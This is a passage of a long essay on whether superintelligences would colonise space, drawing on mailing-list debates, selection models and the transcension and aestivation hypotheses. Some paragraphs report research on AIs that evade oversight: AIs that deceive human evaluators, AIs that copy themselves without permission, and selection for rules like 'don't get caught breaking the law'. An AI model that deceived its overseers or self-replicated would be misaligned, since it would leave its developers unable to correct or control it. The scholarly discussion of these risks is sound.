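Whether any superintelligences expand matters much more. If each one independently has a one in 1,000 chance of expanding, then among 10,000 of them at least one almost certainly will. Among 100, the chance is about 10 percent, and for a lone seed AI on Earth it is still one in 1,000. The argument also requires the superintelligences' choices to be reasonably independent. If they all stay at home for the same good reason, an exception is no more likely among 10,000 of them than it is with only one.

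O'Regan ended his message by wondering where all the expanders were.

### Colonies that lose interest

Bradbury replied the next day that O'Regan had assumed offspring would make the same choice as their parents, though no "law" required them to. Leitl answered that the whole animal kingdom suggested there was such a law, since lines whose offspring consistently fail to reproduce die out.

But animals inherit their drives through genes and can't rewrite them, while Bradbury was talking about minds that could reconsider what their parents wanted. How many of those minds would have to change for the expansion to stop?

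Suppose each expander founds k colonies and then stops expanding permanently, and a share q of the colonies inherits the wish to expand. Each expander then produces kq new expanders on average, and expansion continues if kq is greater than 1. If every expander founds ten colonies and 85 percent of the colonies lose interest, the number of expanders still grows by half each generation, because 10 × 0.15 = 1.5.

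A small group of expanders can still die out by bad luck. If each expander founds two colonies and each colony has a 60 percent chance of inheriting the wish to expand, kq is 1.2, but a line that starts with one expander still has a 44 percent chance of eventually dying out. With three independent founders, the chance that all three lines die out is about 9 percent.

When most colonies lose interest in expanding, the galaxy looks different from the one Leitl described. In the example with ten colonies, space still fills up, but eventually only one settled system in 20 has an active expander. Some of the other 19 never wanted to expand, and the rest have finished expanding.

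An equation that the geneticist George Price developed in the 1970s separates Leitl's point from Bradbury's. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of it that we can write as:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring

Here z is any trait, f is the number of successors an individual leaves, and f̄ is the average of f. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term gives more weight to parents with more successors.

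Suppose 3 of 100 civilisations want to expand. Each of the three founds ten colonies and then loses interest in expanding, while 15 percent of the colonies inherit the wish. In the first generation, selection adds 22.4 percentage points to the expanders' share, but loss of interest among founders and colonies takes away 21.9. The share therefore rises only from 3 to about 3.5 percent.

Selection could also make colonies more likely to inherit the wish to expand. Imagine two equally large groups in which every expander founds ten colonies. Colonies inherit the wish 15 percent of the time in the first group and 30 percent of the time in the second. The second group would have twice as many expanders after one generation and about 1,000 times as many after ten. This works only if colonies also inherit their parents' reliability in passing on the wish. Otherwise the second group stops growing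 faster than the first after one generation.

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, studied the same difficulty in AIs that design their successors. In his model, each program has fixed probabilities of designing various new programs, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants. Fitness doesn't have to rise, because a program could design a slightly less fit one, which designs one slightly less fit still, and so on until fitness approaches zero.

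Harris then also assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which produces only further locked copies with the same fitness. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit. Locked copies preserve the fitness already reached while other programs continue to produce new designs. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs can't change their design strategy after observing one another.

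For Bradbury, this means that selection may continue even if most colonies think for themselves. If expanders occasionally launched colonies that would copy their own goals perfectly forever, those colonies could preserve the wish to expand while others lost it. A mind that wanted to prevent this would have to avoid launching such colonies even occasionally.

### Guards at other stars

Bradbury's other reply to O'Regan was his plan to post simple guard machines at unclaimed stars. He thought a few machines would be enough, since a defender with a whole star system's matter and energy could defeat anything strangers had the resources to send.

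Leitl agreed that if technology has a ceiling that everybody eventually reaches, whoever occupied a system first would presumably win. But he expected a young civilisation to reach that ceiling very quickly. An older one that set out to stop it would arrive to find an opponent with equal technology and far more local resources, so it would need to have guards there already. Leitl therefore thought that a civilisation that wanted to prevent others from expanding would have to carry out a "very rapid but stealthy expansion" of its own.

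Suppose a species takes 150 years to get from its first radio signals to its first superintelligence. A guard D light years away detects the signals after D years and needs at least another D years to arrive, so it has to be within 75 light years to get there in time. The disc of our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and perhaps 1,000 thick, so covering it would take several million guard posts, each watching roughly 20,000 stars. As Bradbury said, this is very little replication for a galaxy of 100 billion stars, but it still means sending machines to every part of the galaxy.

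Leitl also objected that if anyone had adopted this plan, guards were probably already in our solar system and would soon either crush us or start restraining us. Nor could he see why a non-expanding civilisation, which he considered invulnerable at home, would care what happened elsewhere.

The motive is a problem for Bradbury. If a small garrison can defeat any arriving seed, a civilisation with an entire developed solar system surely can too, so it doesn't need garrisons elsewhere to protect itself. Bradbury's other reason, that the civilisation might want the matter later, is better, but it is a reason to expand. Bradbury's guards might make the galaxy quieter, but they wouldn't prevent expanding minds from controlling most of it.

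### Burning the cosmic commons

Leitl and O'Regan argued that expanders would take over. Hanson had already used economics to work out which kinds of expanders a colonising frontier would select for, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a paper he announced to the Extropians in March of that year. He credited the idea to a comment by Carl Feynman.

In his model, "seeds" land at "oases", such as stars, where they grow into colonies and launch more seeds. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on their values, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving and that the wave of colonisation has been travelling long enough for selection to determine what happens at the front.

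The colonists who can keep moving fastest then make up the front. If x is the distance between one colony and the next, and T is the time from one landing to the next, frontier colonists act as if they were maximising x/T. They must also satisfy G = R/(CA) ≥ 1, where R is the resources a colony has for making seeds, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. G is therefore the average number of each colony's seeds that arrive.

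At a stable front, G equals exactly 1, so even if each colony launches an enormous number of seeds, on average only one of them founds another colony. If some colonists at the front had more than one surviving seed each, they could launch a little earlier or aim a little further away. Fewer of their seeds would survive, but they would pull ahead of everyone else, so competition uses up any surplus.

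This makes tough seeds extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, halving that risk reduces A to its square root. A colony that has to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive needs only a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. A seed that is twice as tough is therefore worth making even if it takes up to a million times the resources of an ordinary one.

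Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' values would hurry to catch up instead of building stable civilisations, so the region behind the front might look almost empty.

Other list members questioned the details. Leitl suggested that mutation would produce "squatters" who stayed behind after the pioneers left. Hanson thought this plausible but said it wasn't clear how much such colonists would mutate. In his paper, he says that perhaps its most serious omission is slower waves of colonists with different preferences.

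Wei Dai, another subscriber, thought colonists in the same area might enforce property rights on each other. Hanson replied that any effective enforcement would slow colonisation, and that catching someone who had slipped ahead would become exponentially harder the further ahead they were. Dai then wondered whether cooperating regions would compete only at their borders and leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

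Hanson's result also depends on the length of each journey. *Space races* notes that his colonists settle at short distances, which gives selection many generations to act, while a model with long-range colonisation has few. Crossing the galaxy takes about 10,000 generations in hops of ten light years, but only about ten in hops of 10,000 light years. A trait that starts in 1 percent of colonists and gives them a 5 percent advantage per generation would reach only 1.6 percent in ten generations. A civilisation that sent most of its probes directly from home could therefore settle a galaxy before selection changed its values much.

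Bradbury criticised the paper in August 2001. He thought Hanson had given too little weight to the difficulty of travelling and staying in touch between stars, and proposed a new version of New Hampshire's motto for colonists, "Live free, alone, ill-informed, and sub-optimal or die". For Bradbury, the fundamental question was whether being willing to accept such difficulties gives colonists a selective advantage large enough for them to dominate the universe.

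In Hanson's model, natural selection favours colonists who spend everything on staying at the frontier, even if they would have been happier at home. Bradbury gave good reasons to think a colonist's life would be poor, but they don't show that colonists would be rare. His suggestion that a mind in control of an entire solar system might forbid launches is a stronger objection to the model, because Hanson assumed that colonies were free to leave. However, a ban in one system would only stop launches from that system. To stop the wave of colonisation, every system it could pass through would need a similar ban.

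A fast frontier might still contain minds with many different goals. A civilisation that wanted a galaxy full of happy citizens could send probes as fast as possible and build the citizens' homes later, behind the front. It would lose the race only if it put too many resources into happiness too early. The colonists in Hanson's model are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the colonisation wave. Selection at the frontier could therefore favour patience and good planning without favouring a desire to expand for its own sake.

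### When there is nothing to select

In late 1998, Leitl and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about whether minds after a Singularity would still differ in the ways that natural selection requires. When it became clear that they were talking past each other, Yudkowsky wrote out what he thought each of them was assuming.

By his account, Leitl expected many competing entities with conflicting goals, and thought some might try to destroy or eat others. Yudkowsky believed that there were objective values, and that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on them "just like pictures of the truth". Leitl also thought evolution was usually the best way to produce something robust, because anything an intelligence designed could fail completely if one part failed. Yudkowsky blamed this fragility on human designers, who are slow and can attend to only one thing at a time. He thought a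 superintelligence could do much better than either humans or evolution.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the claim that intelligent minds would converge on the same values. But Yudkowsky had another argument for convergence that doesn't depend on objective values. There might be one obviously best way to obtain computing power, such as expanding at the speed of light or diving into a black hole. If so, every superintelligence would choose it, leaving no differences for selection to act on. Whether they all expanded or none did, selection would not be the reason.

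Leitl thought a civilisation of identical minds would be unstable because part of one clone might malfunction, start multiplying and quickly spread through the rest. Yudkowsky replied that the maximum complexity of an accidental attack grows only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so the necessary defences would also grow slowly.

Presumably he was thinking of a blind search. Finding a particular pattern of n bits by chance takes about 2^n attempts, so 10^30 attempts would find a pattern of about 100 bits, and doubling the attempts would add only one more bit. But evolution can build an attack step by step, starting with a fragment of code that copies itself slightly too often. Simple organisms improved in the same way. Yudkowsky's defence would therefore have to catch such fragments early. A mind that regularly checked its own parts might manage this, particularly if nobody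 was deliberately attacking it.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AIs on Earth will meet the conditions for natural selection. He expects many different AIs, rather than one that suddenly takes over, because companies, armies and individuals want systems for different purposes. He also expects new AIs to resemble old ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what works, and some AIs to spread more widely than others. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it may bring its owner more profit and attract more imitators.

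Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. The three conditions for natural selection can't establish this alone, since they also apply to web browsers and don't determine which traits will do best. Which traits do best depends on who or what decides which AIs get copied.

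The disagreement continued in 2026. In *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Boudry (2026) argued that AI was not yet a Darwinian threat. A reply called the threat "too grave to be left to intuition". The word "domesticated" recalls Drexler's comparison of AI systems to livestock. If developers noticed a model trying to copy itself without permission, they could delete it and train its successors differently.

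The developers would have to notice, however. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators gives AIs an advantage on top of real ability, selection will favour both ability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Distance would also weaken the developers' control, because people on Earth would learn about a colony's bad behaviour at Proxima Centauri four years after it happened.

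Bostrom had proposed a more general solution in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay he shared with the SL4 mailing list. He feared that competition could gradually eliminate everything that makes life worthwhile, even as minds became more capable. Minds that spent time on humour, love, art or play might lose to minds that only worked. He argued that in some circumstances the only remedy would be a singleton, which could coordinate everyone and change which kinds of mind did well.

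Sebastian Hagen, who discussed the essay on a small mailing list, thought two civilisations were unlikely to become superintelligent at about the same time, so the earlier one wouldn't need to be efficient. Michael Wilson, another subscriber, agreed that the real problem was competition within a civilisation. He added that preventing its members from harming one another wouldn't be enough, because they could still compete in other ways. Hagen himself was a possible example, as he said that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading.

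Leitl's argument relies mainly on selection, which a singleton would remove. If it wanted to stay at home and could control all its parts, no dissenters would launch probes and no descendants would outnumber it. If it wanted to expand, its own goals would explain the expansion. Selection could still have influenced how it arose, for instance by favouring ruthless AIs in an earlier period of competition.

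Bradbury and Leitl disagreed about which of their scenarios needed such a ruler. Bradbury thought Leitl's would work only if someone seized most of the matter in a system and crushed every other intelligence there. Leitl replied that things would go on expanding as they always had, and that only stopping them would require control. Whenever a subsystem a light day or so away decided to explore, he said, everyone would have to be alerted and rush to intercept it.

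Leitl seems right about a civilisation with many independent members. It can expand if only a few of them want to, but it stays at home only if everyone who could leave decides not to or is prevented. The same isn't true of a single seed AI that gets far ahead of everyone else, because it may never have independent members. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly said that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but both mostly compete on larger scales.

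A singleton would find it harder to prevent selection once it had expanded. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that posthuman evolution need not be expansionist because it won't involve natural selection. Craig Walton, an earth scientist, disagreed in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. He argued that the speed of light would prevent distant parts of an AI from sharing everything they knew, and that each part would have to adapt to the energy and materials around it. He concluded that an AI determined to escape evolution would have to avoid expanding altogether.

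This claim is too strong, because parts of a mind can know different things and build with different materials while wanting the same thing. Selection could change the mind's goals only if the differences affected both what its parts wanted and how much they spread, and if new colonies inherited those differences. A singleton could try to prevent this by checking copies, sending probes only from home, or forbidding colonies to found others. But these precautions would have to keep working in places it couldn't see or reach for years. If it cared more about keeping its goals than about anything it could do with more stars, it might accept Walton's conclusion and stay at home.

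## Would a superintelligence prefer to concentrate inward?

A mind that stayed at home to protect its goals would give up the rest of the universe. Bradbury thought it would lose very little, because physics makes distant matter nearly useless to a mind that thinks fast enough.

Light takes a little over eight minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do, those eight minutes last about 16 years. A message to Proxima Centauri would take more than 4 million years, and so would the reply. Leitl made the same conversion in September 2002, when he described a neighbouring star's resources as "several megayears remote in subjective terms".

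Delays matter inside a single mind too. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. To be equally well connected, a mind a million times faster would have to send signals across itself in ten billionths of a second, and light travels only three metres in that time. If the mind filled a planet the size of Earth, a signal would take about 12 subjective hours to cross it.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an online essay from about 2011, extends the argument to minds a billion times faster than ours. Light would travel 30 centimetres per subjective second (the essay mistakenly gives 300), and the core of such a mind would have to fit into roughly the space of a desktop computer. The essay concludes that complexity naturally grows "inwards, not outwards".

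### What a second star would add

Bradbury's first objection to Yudkowsky was that light delays reduce the benefit of extra matter. How quickly the benefit falls depends on where the matter goes. At constant density, eight times as much matter makes a mind only twice as wide, so its longest delay only doubles. Matter that stays around another star is far less useful. A mind that filled the solar system out to Neptune would be about eight light hours across. Adding a similar system four light years away would double its matter but make its longest delay more than 4,000 times as long.

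Bradbury doubted that even extra memory would help, because a mind would have to sort through more details to find the few worth serious thought. This argument is less convincing, since finding an item in a sorted archive takes only one more step each time the archive doubles, and a mind could leave distracting memories in storage.

His point about communication is better. He thought that civilisations with more than 10^50 bits would have to get very close to each other to say anything meaningful. If a link between two of them carried 10^30 bits per second, far more than any link people have built, sending 10^50 bits would take 10^20 seconds, or about three trillion years. Distant minds would therefore know only a tiny part of what the others knew.

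In July 2000, Bradbury described leaving as exile. He thought a settler could live like a hermit in the forest, but wouldn't build a megacity there knowing that others had already built one and were far ahead. He asked whether the colonists would have left England if they had known they could achieve only a pale reflection of what England would become. The example is imperfect because one group of those colonies eventually overtook England. But those colonies were months away by ship, while Bradbury's settlers would be millions of subjective years away.

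A bigger problem is that Bradbury, in the same message, expected many civilisations to develop until they reached the limits of physics and then plateau unless they learned to engineer subatomic matter. Once the home civilisation plateaus, it stops pulling ahead of its settlers, so a settler whose news is millions of subjective years old misses much less. Exile is therefore a good reason to postpone leaving, but a weaker reason to stay forever. It also matters only to a mind that travels in person, since a mind that launches a probe can stay where it is.

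Readers of the essay on subjective time raised similar objections. One thought that living a million times longer would make up for the impatience of thinking a million times faster. Another pointed out that an AI bound for Alpha Centauri could slow its own clock until the trip seemed acceptably short. The essay's author replied that the real obstacle was economic, because a starship might double a population in a few hundred years, while AIs at home could double theirs every few years by improving their computers. A reader answered that such fast minds would soon, in calendar time, exhaust these improvements and then have to compete for resources.

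The essay also predicts that light delays would split the fast world into countless cultures, and that strong singletons would be unlikely or impossible. That makes it very hard to explain why all these cultures would decide to stay home. One reader imagined an isolated culture on each of Earth's 126 billion acres, with enough matter and energy to reach space, and expected somebody to leave very soon.

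### Fast parts in a slow whole

Leitl accepted the delays but saw no reason for growth to stop at a radius of 1.25 light hours. He proposed a hierarchy, with very rapid activity in each small region and slower, looser coordination over longer distances. Human bodies work a little like this, since a reflex takes milliseconds and a considered decision takes seconds. He wrote that an animal the size of a mountain would twitch where you poked it but would converse slowly.

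A mind that reaches to Neptune's orbit could be made of parts a few metres wide that each think a million times faster than a human. Sending a question from one side to the other and getting an answer would take nearly 2,000 subjective years, so the parts would have to do almost all their thinking alone. The mind as a whole could still settle more than 500 questions per calendar year, one after another, which is plenty for decisions such as when to move a planet.

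Between stars, the whole would be slower still, and might more naturally be called a federation. Leitl didn't object to that. He agreed that a neighbouring star was of no use to him personally, because someone has to be there to use it, but he took this as an argument for having offspring. A parent, he said, doesn't consider resources wasted when her child uses them. Light delay therefore doesn't determine whether a superintelligence would found colonies. It would make the colonies separate minds, which a parent might welcome but which might worry anyone who, like Bradbury, sees them as future rivals.

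### The transcension hypothesis

In *Practical Cosmology*, Giulio Prisco (2002) told the Extropians list about a paper by the futurist John Smart that went much further than Bradbury. According to Smart, soon after a civilisation becomes able to expand into space, it becomes able to leave ordinary space-time for somewhere more attractive, and does so. Smart published the full version in 2012 as *The transcension hypothesis*.

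Smart borrows a distinction from biology between evolution, which is experimental and unpredictable, and development, which reliably produces the same results. Identical twins, for example, differ in many small ways but pass through the same stages as they grow up. He thinks the universe has both kinds of process, and that turning inward is a developmental stage that all sufficiently advanced civilisations reach.

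His evidence is a trend toward density and efficiency. The most complex things in cosmic history have appeared in smaller and smaller places, from galaxies to planets, living cells, brains and computer chips, and they do more with each unit of space, time, energy and matter. He calls this "STEM compression", after the four initials, according to Centauri Dreams. A human brain does use far more power for its mass than the Sun produces, at about 14 watts per kilogram, or roughly 70,000 times as much.

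Smart expects the trend to end in something like a black hole. In a late 2021 essay, he again suggested that civilisations in such places might connect "instantly" with all the others that had taken the same path. They would compare what each had learned and might then make something more complex, perhaps a new universe.

He also made two predictions that astronomers could test. If he is right, each civilisation's stray radio signals should stop around the time of its Singularity. The inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilisations would have had longer to disappear, should also have fewer planets with signs of life than the outer part. Nobody has yet detected another civilisation's signals, so the first prediction remains untested.

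The trend toward density doesn't support the conclusion well, because things can get smaller while their total amount grows. Engineers have been shrinking transistors for over sixty years, and people now make vastly more of them, enough to fill warehouses. Animals with large brains that use a lot of energy have also spread out; humans, for example, have settled every continent.

Staying near a black hole also conflicts with the original reason for becoming dense. Time passes more slowly there, so the rest of the universe's history would seem to go by quickly and a meeting in the distant future would seem to come soon, but the mind would also get less thinking done for each year that passes outside. Suppose a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human hovers where time runs a million times slower. Measured by time far from the black hole, it thinks at human speed. If the black hole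 had the mass of the Sun, the mind would have to stay about six millimetres from the point of no return.

Leitl (2002) objected in reply to Prisco that the idea was difficult to refute because it required "magic physics", meaning the engineering of space-time. He repeated his argument about exceptions and added that the hypothesis worked only if civilisations left almost at once or if leaving also destroyed any probes they had already launched. He preferred the explanation that intelligent life is very rare, because it needed no such assumptions.

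Hanson made the same objection in *Transcend or Die*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Turning inward explains a quiet galaxy only if every civilisation does it. If a billion civilisations had arisen in our galaxy, a figure Bradbury once used, and each decided independently, each one's chance of expanding would have to be no more than about one in 1.4 billion for the galaxy to have at least even odds of staying quiet.

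Smart answers that development is reliable and that civilisations that resist transcension are rare failures. But biological development is nowhere near reliable enough to support this. About 3 percent of human babies have a serious birth defect, and Smart said in a 2021 reply to a reader that an embryo's survival is very questionable at the start and becomes more secure later. A civilisation that has just learned to build probes is presumably still at the risky stage.

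The essay on subjective time argues that the silent sky is evidence that advanced minds turn inward. It considers four possibilities, since there are either many aliens or none, and advanced minds either expand or turn inward. We don't see a galaxy full of expanding aliens, so we can rule out the combination of many aliens and expansion, which makes turning inward more likely than before. This reasoning is valid, but the effect may be small. Someone who starts with even odds on both questions should raise the probability of turning inward from 50 to 67 percent, but if they were instead 90 percent sure that we are alone, they should raise it only to about 53 percent.

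### Cold computers at the edge of the galaxy

Bradbury later developed a more physical version of his view with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Their 2006 paper uses only known physics and asks where a civilisation would go if it mainly wanted to process information. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from a limit on how many bits a computer can process:

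I_max = ΔE/(k_B T ln 2)

Here ΔE is the energy the computer uses, T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A colder computer can process more bits with the same energy. At 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of the background radiation that fills the universe, it can process about 100 times as many as at room temperature.

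Starlight warms objects between the stars, so they are colder further from the centre of the galaxy, where there is less of it. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expected advanced civilisations to migrate outward until matter became too scarce to go further. Their hypothesis favours small, compact and highly efficient civilisations, and they saw no likely gain from scattering parts of one across the galaxy.

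However, the benefit of moving may be small. Their figures for starlight and background radiation imply that a perfectly black object in interstellar space near the Sun would settle at about 3.5 kelvins, compared with 2.7 if there were no starlight. Moving from our region to the darkest part of the galaxy would therefore improve its efficiency by less than 30 percent. Objects made of other materials can be warmer and might gain more, but most of the benefit comes from getting away from one's own star.

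A powerful computer also has to get rid of heat, which makes it harder to keep compact. If a Matrioshka brain used the Sun's entire output, its outermost shell would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is to stay at room temperature. At 30 kelvins, the shell would have to be 100 times as wide, and light from the centre would take a day to reach it. For the same power, halving the temperature of the outer surface requires a machine four times as wide, so a mind can be both small and cold only if it uses little power.

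### City-states and empires

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, added arguments about motive. He thought many transhumanists contradicted themselves. They explained human expansion by natural selection and expected our successors to leave biology behind, but assumed those successors would still want to expand. He argued that filling every available niche is a consequence of natural selection, not a property of life or intelligence as such, so minds that no longer evolve this way would have no reason to do it.

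He compared two models of civilisation. An "empire-state" spreads among the stars and keeps adding territory and inhabitants. A "city-state" tries to perfect what it has and limits its size because delays, noise and limited bandwidth would make a larger civilisation less efficient. He expected real civilisations to resemble the city-state more.

Ćirković argued that a city-state wouldn't need to move even when its star died, because ordinary fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy and the dead star's gravity could supply at least ten times more. A civilisation that used only as much power as humanity does, about 20 terawatts, could last even longer than he suggested. Fusing the hydrogen in Jupiter alone would supply it for more than a billion trillion years.

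He also had moral and political reasons. Colonists would contaminate or replace life on other planets, and an empire could turn the forces it built for conquest against its own citizens. These are good reasons for a civilisation of many people to be careful, but they matter less to a single mind that wants a lifeless star, because there would be no citizens to oppress and no biosphere to contaminate. He also called Hanson's picture of colonists burning the cosmic commons almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansion. But Hanson was describing what competition would produce, and showing that the outcome is wasteful doesn't show that it can be avoided.

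Ćirković considered his historical argument his weakest. He counted no more than two dozen empires in human history, compared with countless city-states from Greece to the Andes. The Greek example supports expansion at least as well as inward concentration, because Greek cities founded colonies from Spain to the Black Sea.

Ćirković's main claim, about niche-filling, is a more careful version of Bradbury's point about hormones. Like that point, it removes one motive for expanding but leaves the instrumental ones. Ćirković supplied one of these himself, since both of his papers adopt the Intelligence Principle of the historian of science Steven Dick, which holds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A civilisation that obeyed this principle would want more matter whenever more matter improved its intelligence. Light delay limits how much a single mind can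 improve in this way, but a second mind at another star could still discover things that the first missed.

When Centauri Dreams summarised Ćirković's paper in 2008, one reader objected that any culture might spread out to avoid losing everything in one disaster. Ćirković had assumed that the civilisations he described were already safe from nearly all disasters. This answers the objection only for a civilisation that is confident it is that safe.

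### Waiting for the universe to cool

In May 2002, Leitl asked what a civilisation would do once it had put every atom in its system to use. Bradbury suggested exploring everything nanotechnology could build, then inventing new art until it became uninteresting. After that, he wrote, "you hit the suspend button until your protons decay". Yudkowsky replied, "You have fun," and linked to an essay on how to do that.

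Fifteen years later, Sandberg, by then at Oxford, proposed a practical reason to press the button. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that we see no aliens because they are waiting for the universe to get colder. They called this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

The argument uses Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Computers can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means keeping intermediate results and then retracing their steps. But even the best possible computer makes occasional errors, and resetting the memory it uses to correct them erases bits.

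As the universe expands, its background radiation cools, so each joule can be used to erase more bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that the temperature would reach its minimum, about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvins, in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By their figures, the mass of Earth could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could power now.

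A mind that plans to wait still has a reason to claim other stars. No amount of territory would multiply its resources by 10^30, but it can expand and also wait, and the two gains multiply. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilisation expands first, gathers raw materials and then goes quiet. They say that civilisations could wait without expanding, but that this would not answer the Fermi question. A patient mind also has a reason to hurry at the start, because stars are burning the fuel it wants to save. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that even a society with a constant population might want to "turn off the stars".

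Charles Bennett, a founder of the physics of reversible computing, replied with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that erasing a bit doesn't fundamentally require energy. It moves disorder, or entropy, from the computer's memory into something else. The waiting argument assumes that the disorder must go into the background radiation, whose temperature determines how much energy erasure takes. But the universe is still full of matter that could absorb more disorder, and each unit of that unused capacity always allows one bit to be erased.

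A civilisation could use two blocks of matter, one hotter than the other. An engine that runs on the temperature difference can power the erasures and push the disorder into the cooler block, until both blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S)/ln 2

where S is the blocks' entropy at the start and S_max is the most they could hold with the same total energy. If the blocks are identical and start at 600 and 300 kelvins, they end at 450 kelvins, whether they do it today or in a trillion years. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the calculation, so waiting gains nothing.

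Waiting would help only after a civilisation had used up all such differences. Its matter would then all be at one temperature, and the only difference left would be between that matter and the sky. If the matter were at 30 kelvins, letting the sky cool from 3 kelvins to 0.3 before starting would allow about 14 times as many erasures. Even then, Bennett and colleagues say, the civilisation could avoid waiting while it could still reach new matter. It could build an insulated container from some of that matter, trap background radiation inside and use it as another place to put disorder.

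They conclude that, until a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up, it has no reason to wait. They see the cooling of the universe as another reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be worthless. They admit that their model leaves out much of cosmology, and that waiting may bring no benefit even at the very end. Their objection seems decisive against the idea that minds are waiting now, but both papers agree that taking control of the matter comes first.

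Bennett and colleagues also mention that driving a computation forward at a finite speed loses energy, as friction does, which affects the case for small, fast minds. The energy lost per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so a mind that ran a thousand times slower could use about a thousandth as much energy per step, until errors that build up over time cancelled the saving. A mind with plenty of hardware but little fuel should therefore think slowly. Distances would also matter less to a slow mind, because it would experience a shorter wait for signals to arrive. A signal from Proxima Centauri takes about four years to reach us, which would feel like 4 million years to a mind running at a million times human speed.

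### A small core with a large estate

Even a mind that wants to stay small and fast can control a lot of matter outside itself. Bradbury made an exception for matter stored as fuel. In the essay on subjective time, the desktop-sized core can have a larger, slower store of knowledge. Ćirković's city-state might fetch resources from nearby planetary systems, and he expected it to watch the galaxy through interstellar probes, as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad.

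A mind could, in principle, bring fuel home from other stars using much less energy than the fuel would release, although Leitl called moving resources between stars "ridiculously expensive" and expected only information to make the trip. The energy required depends on the square of the speed, and at 1 percent of the speed of light, a kilogram of hydrogen has less than 1 percent as much kinetic energy as it would release in fusion. That leaves a large gain even after generous allowances for waste and for slowing the cargo down. Delivery from the nearest star would take more than 400 years, so a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do would probably want to pause itself while it waited.

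Guards would take even less. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that the amount of space a civilisation's probes have reached matters, rather than how much of it the civilisation has exploited. Suppose a region has room for a newcomer to double its strength 40 times. An older civilisation that stopped at 33 doublings there would use less than 1 percent of the region's capacity but be more than eight billion times as strong as a newcomer that had just arrived. The older civilisation could build up further wherever it saw a threat.

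We can therefore infer a lot from light delay about a mind's physical layout, but much less about how much it would own. A mind that only wants its own train of thought to run as fast as possible has little use for a second star, except as fuel or protection. A mind that wants as much thinking as possible, no matter who does it, would take every star it could reach and put a small, fast mind at each one.

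## Would it avoid founding colonies that could become rivals?

A superintelligence that put a mind at every star it reached would soon have neighbours it couldn't supervise. Bradbury thought this was a better reason to expect no colonies than the energy needed for the trip. On 16 November 2001 he commented on an article that put the energy for an interstellar journey at 1.5 × 10^26 joules, less than half of what the Sun gives off every second. In a message that another subscriber, Charles Hixson (2001), quoted in *Macrolife*, Bradbury concluded that civilisations were much more likely to frown on colonies because they "are likely to be competitors". The following September he warned that resources sent far away "might mature as ungrateful children".

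Yudkowsky replied within hours that the point was very interesting but probably an anthropomorphism, left over from battles between human tribes. He worked out its strongest form, in which long delays between the parts of any mind set them against each other, so every superintelligence packs itself into the densest space it can build. But he couldn't see why minds would break up like this, or why more delay would make it worse. Even if small differences in goals built up, he expected each part to find the others better than nothing.

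### What would have to be true

Yudkowsky's formal hypothesis was that, for virtually all superintelligences, the harm of creating a distant mind outweighs anything a colony might achieve. He thought six other claims would have to support it:

1. Matter and energy are not conserved. A friendly superintelligence would then explore only to rescue civilisations that had not yet had a Singularity, and an unfriendly one would have no reason to explore at all.
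2. Nothing gets around the speed of light over such distances, not even a wormhole that a slower ship carries with it.
3. Any mind expects a sufficiently distant offspring to become slightly worse than ideal, and would rather have no offspring than a slightly worse one. Even a cooperative offspring might demand a share of some resource that is unique to each universe.
4. Other civilisations are unlikely enough to become competitors that the known harm of creating a colony outweighs the chance of finding one of them in time.
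5. No superintelligence can build a probe that is able to absorb such a civilisation but doesn't think independently.
6. Minds that have broken away tend to break up further, so a single colony could lead to exponentially many.

"Sounds like a pretty hostile picture of the universe," he added.

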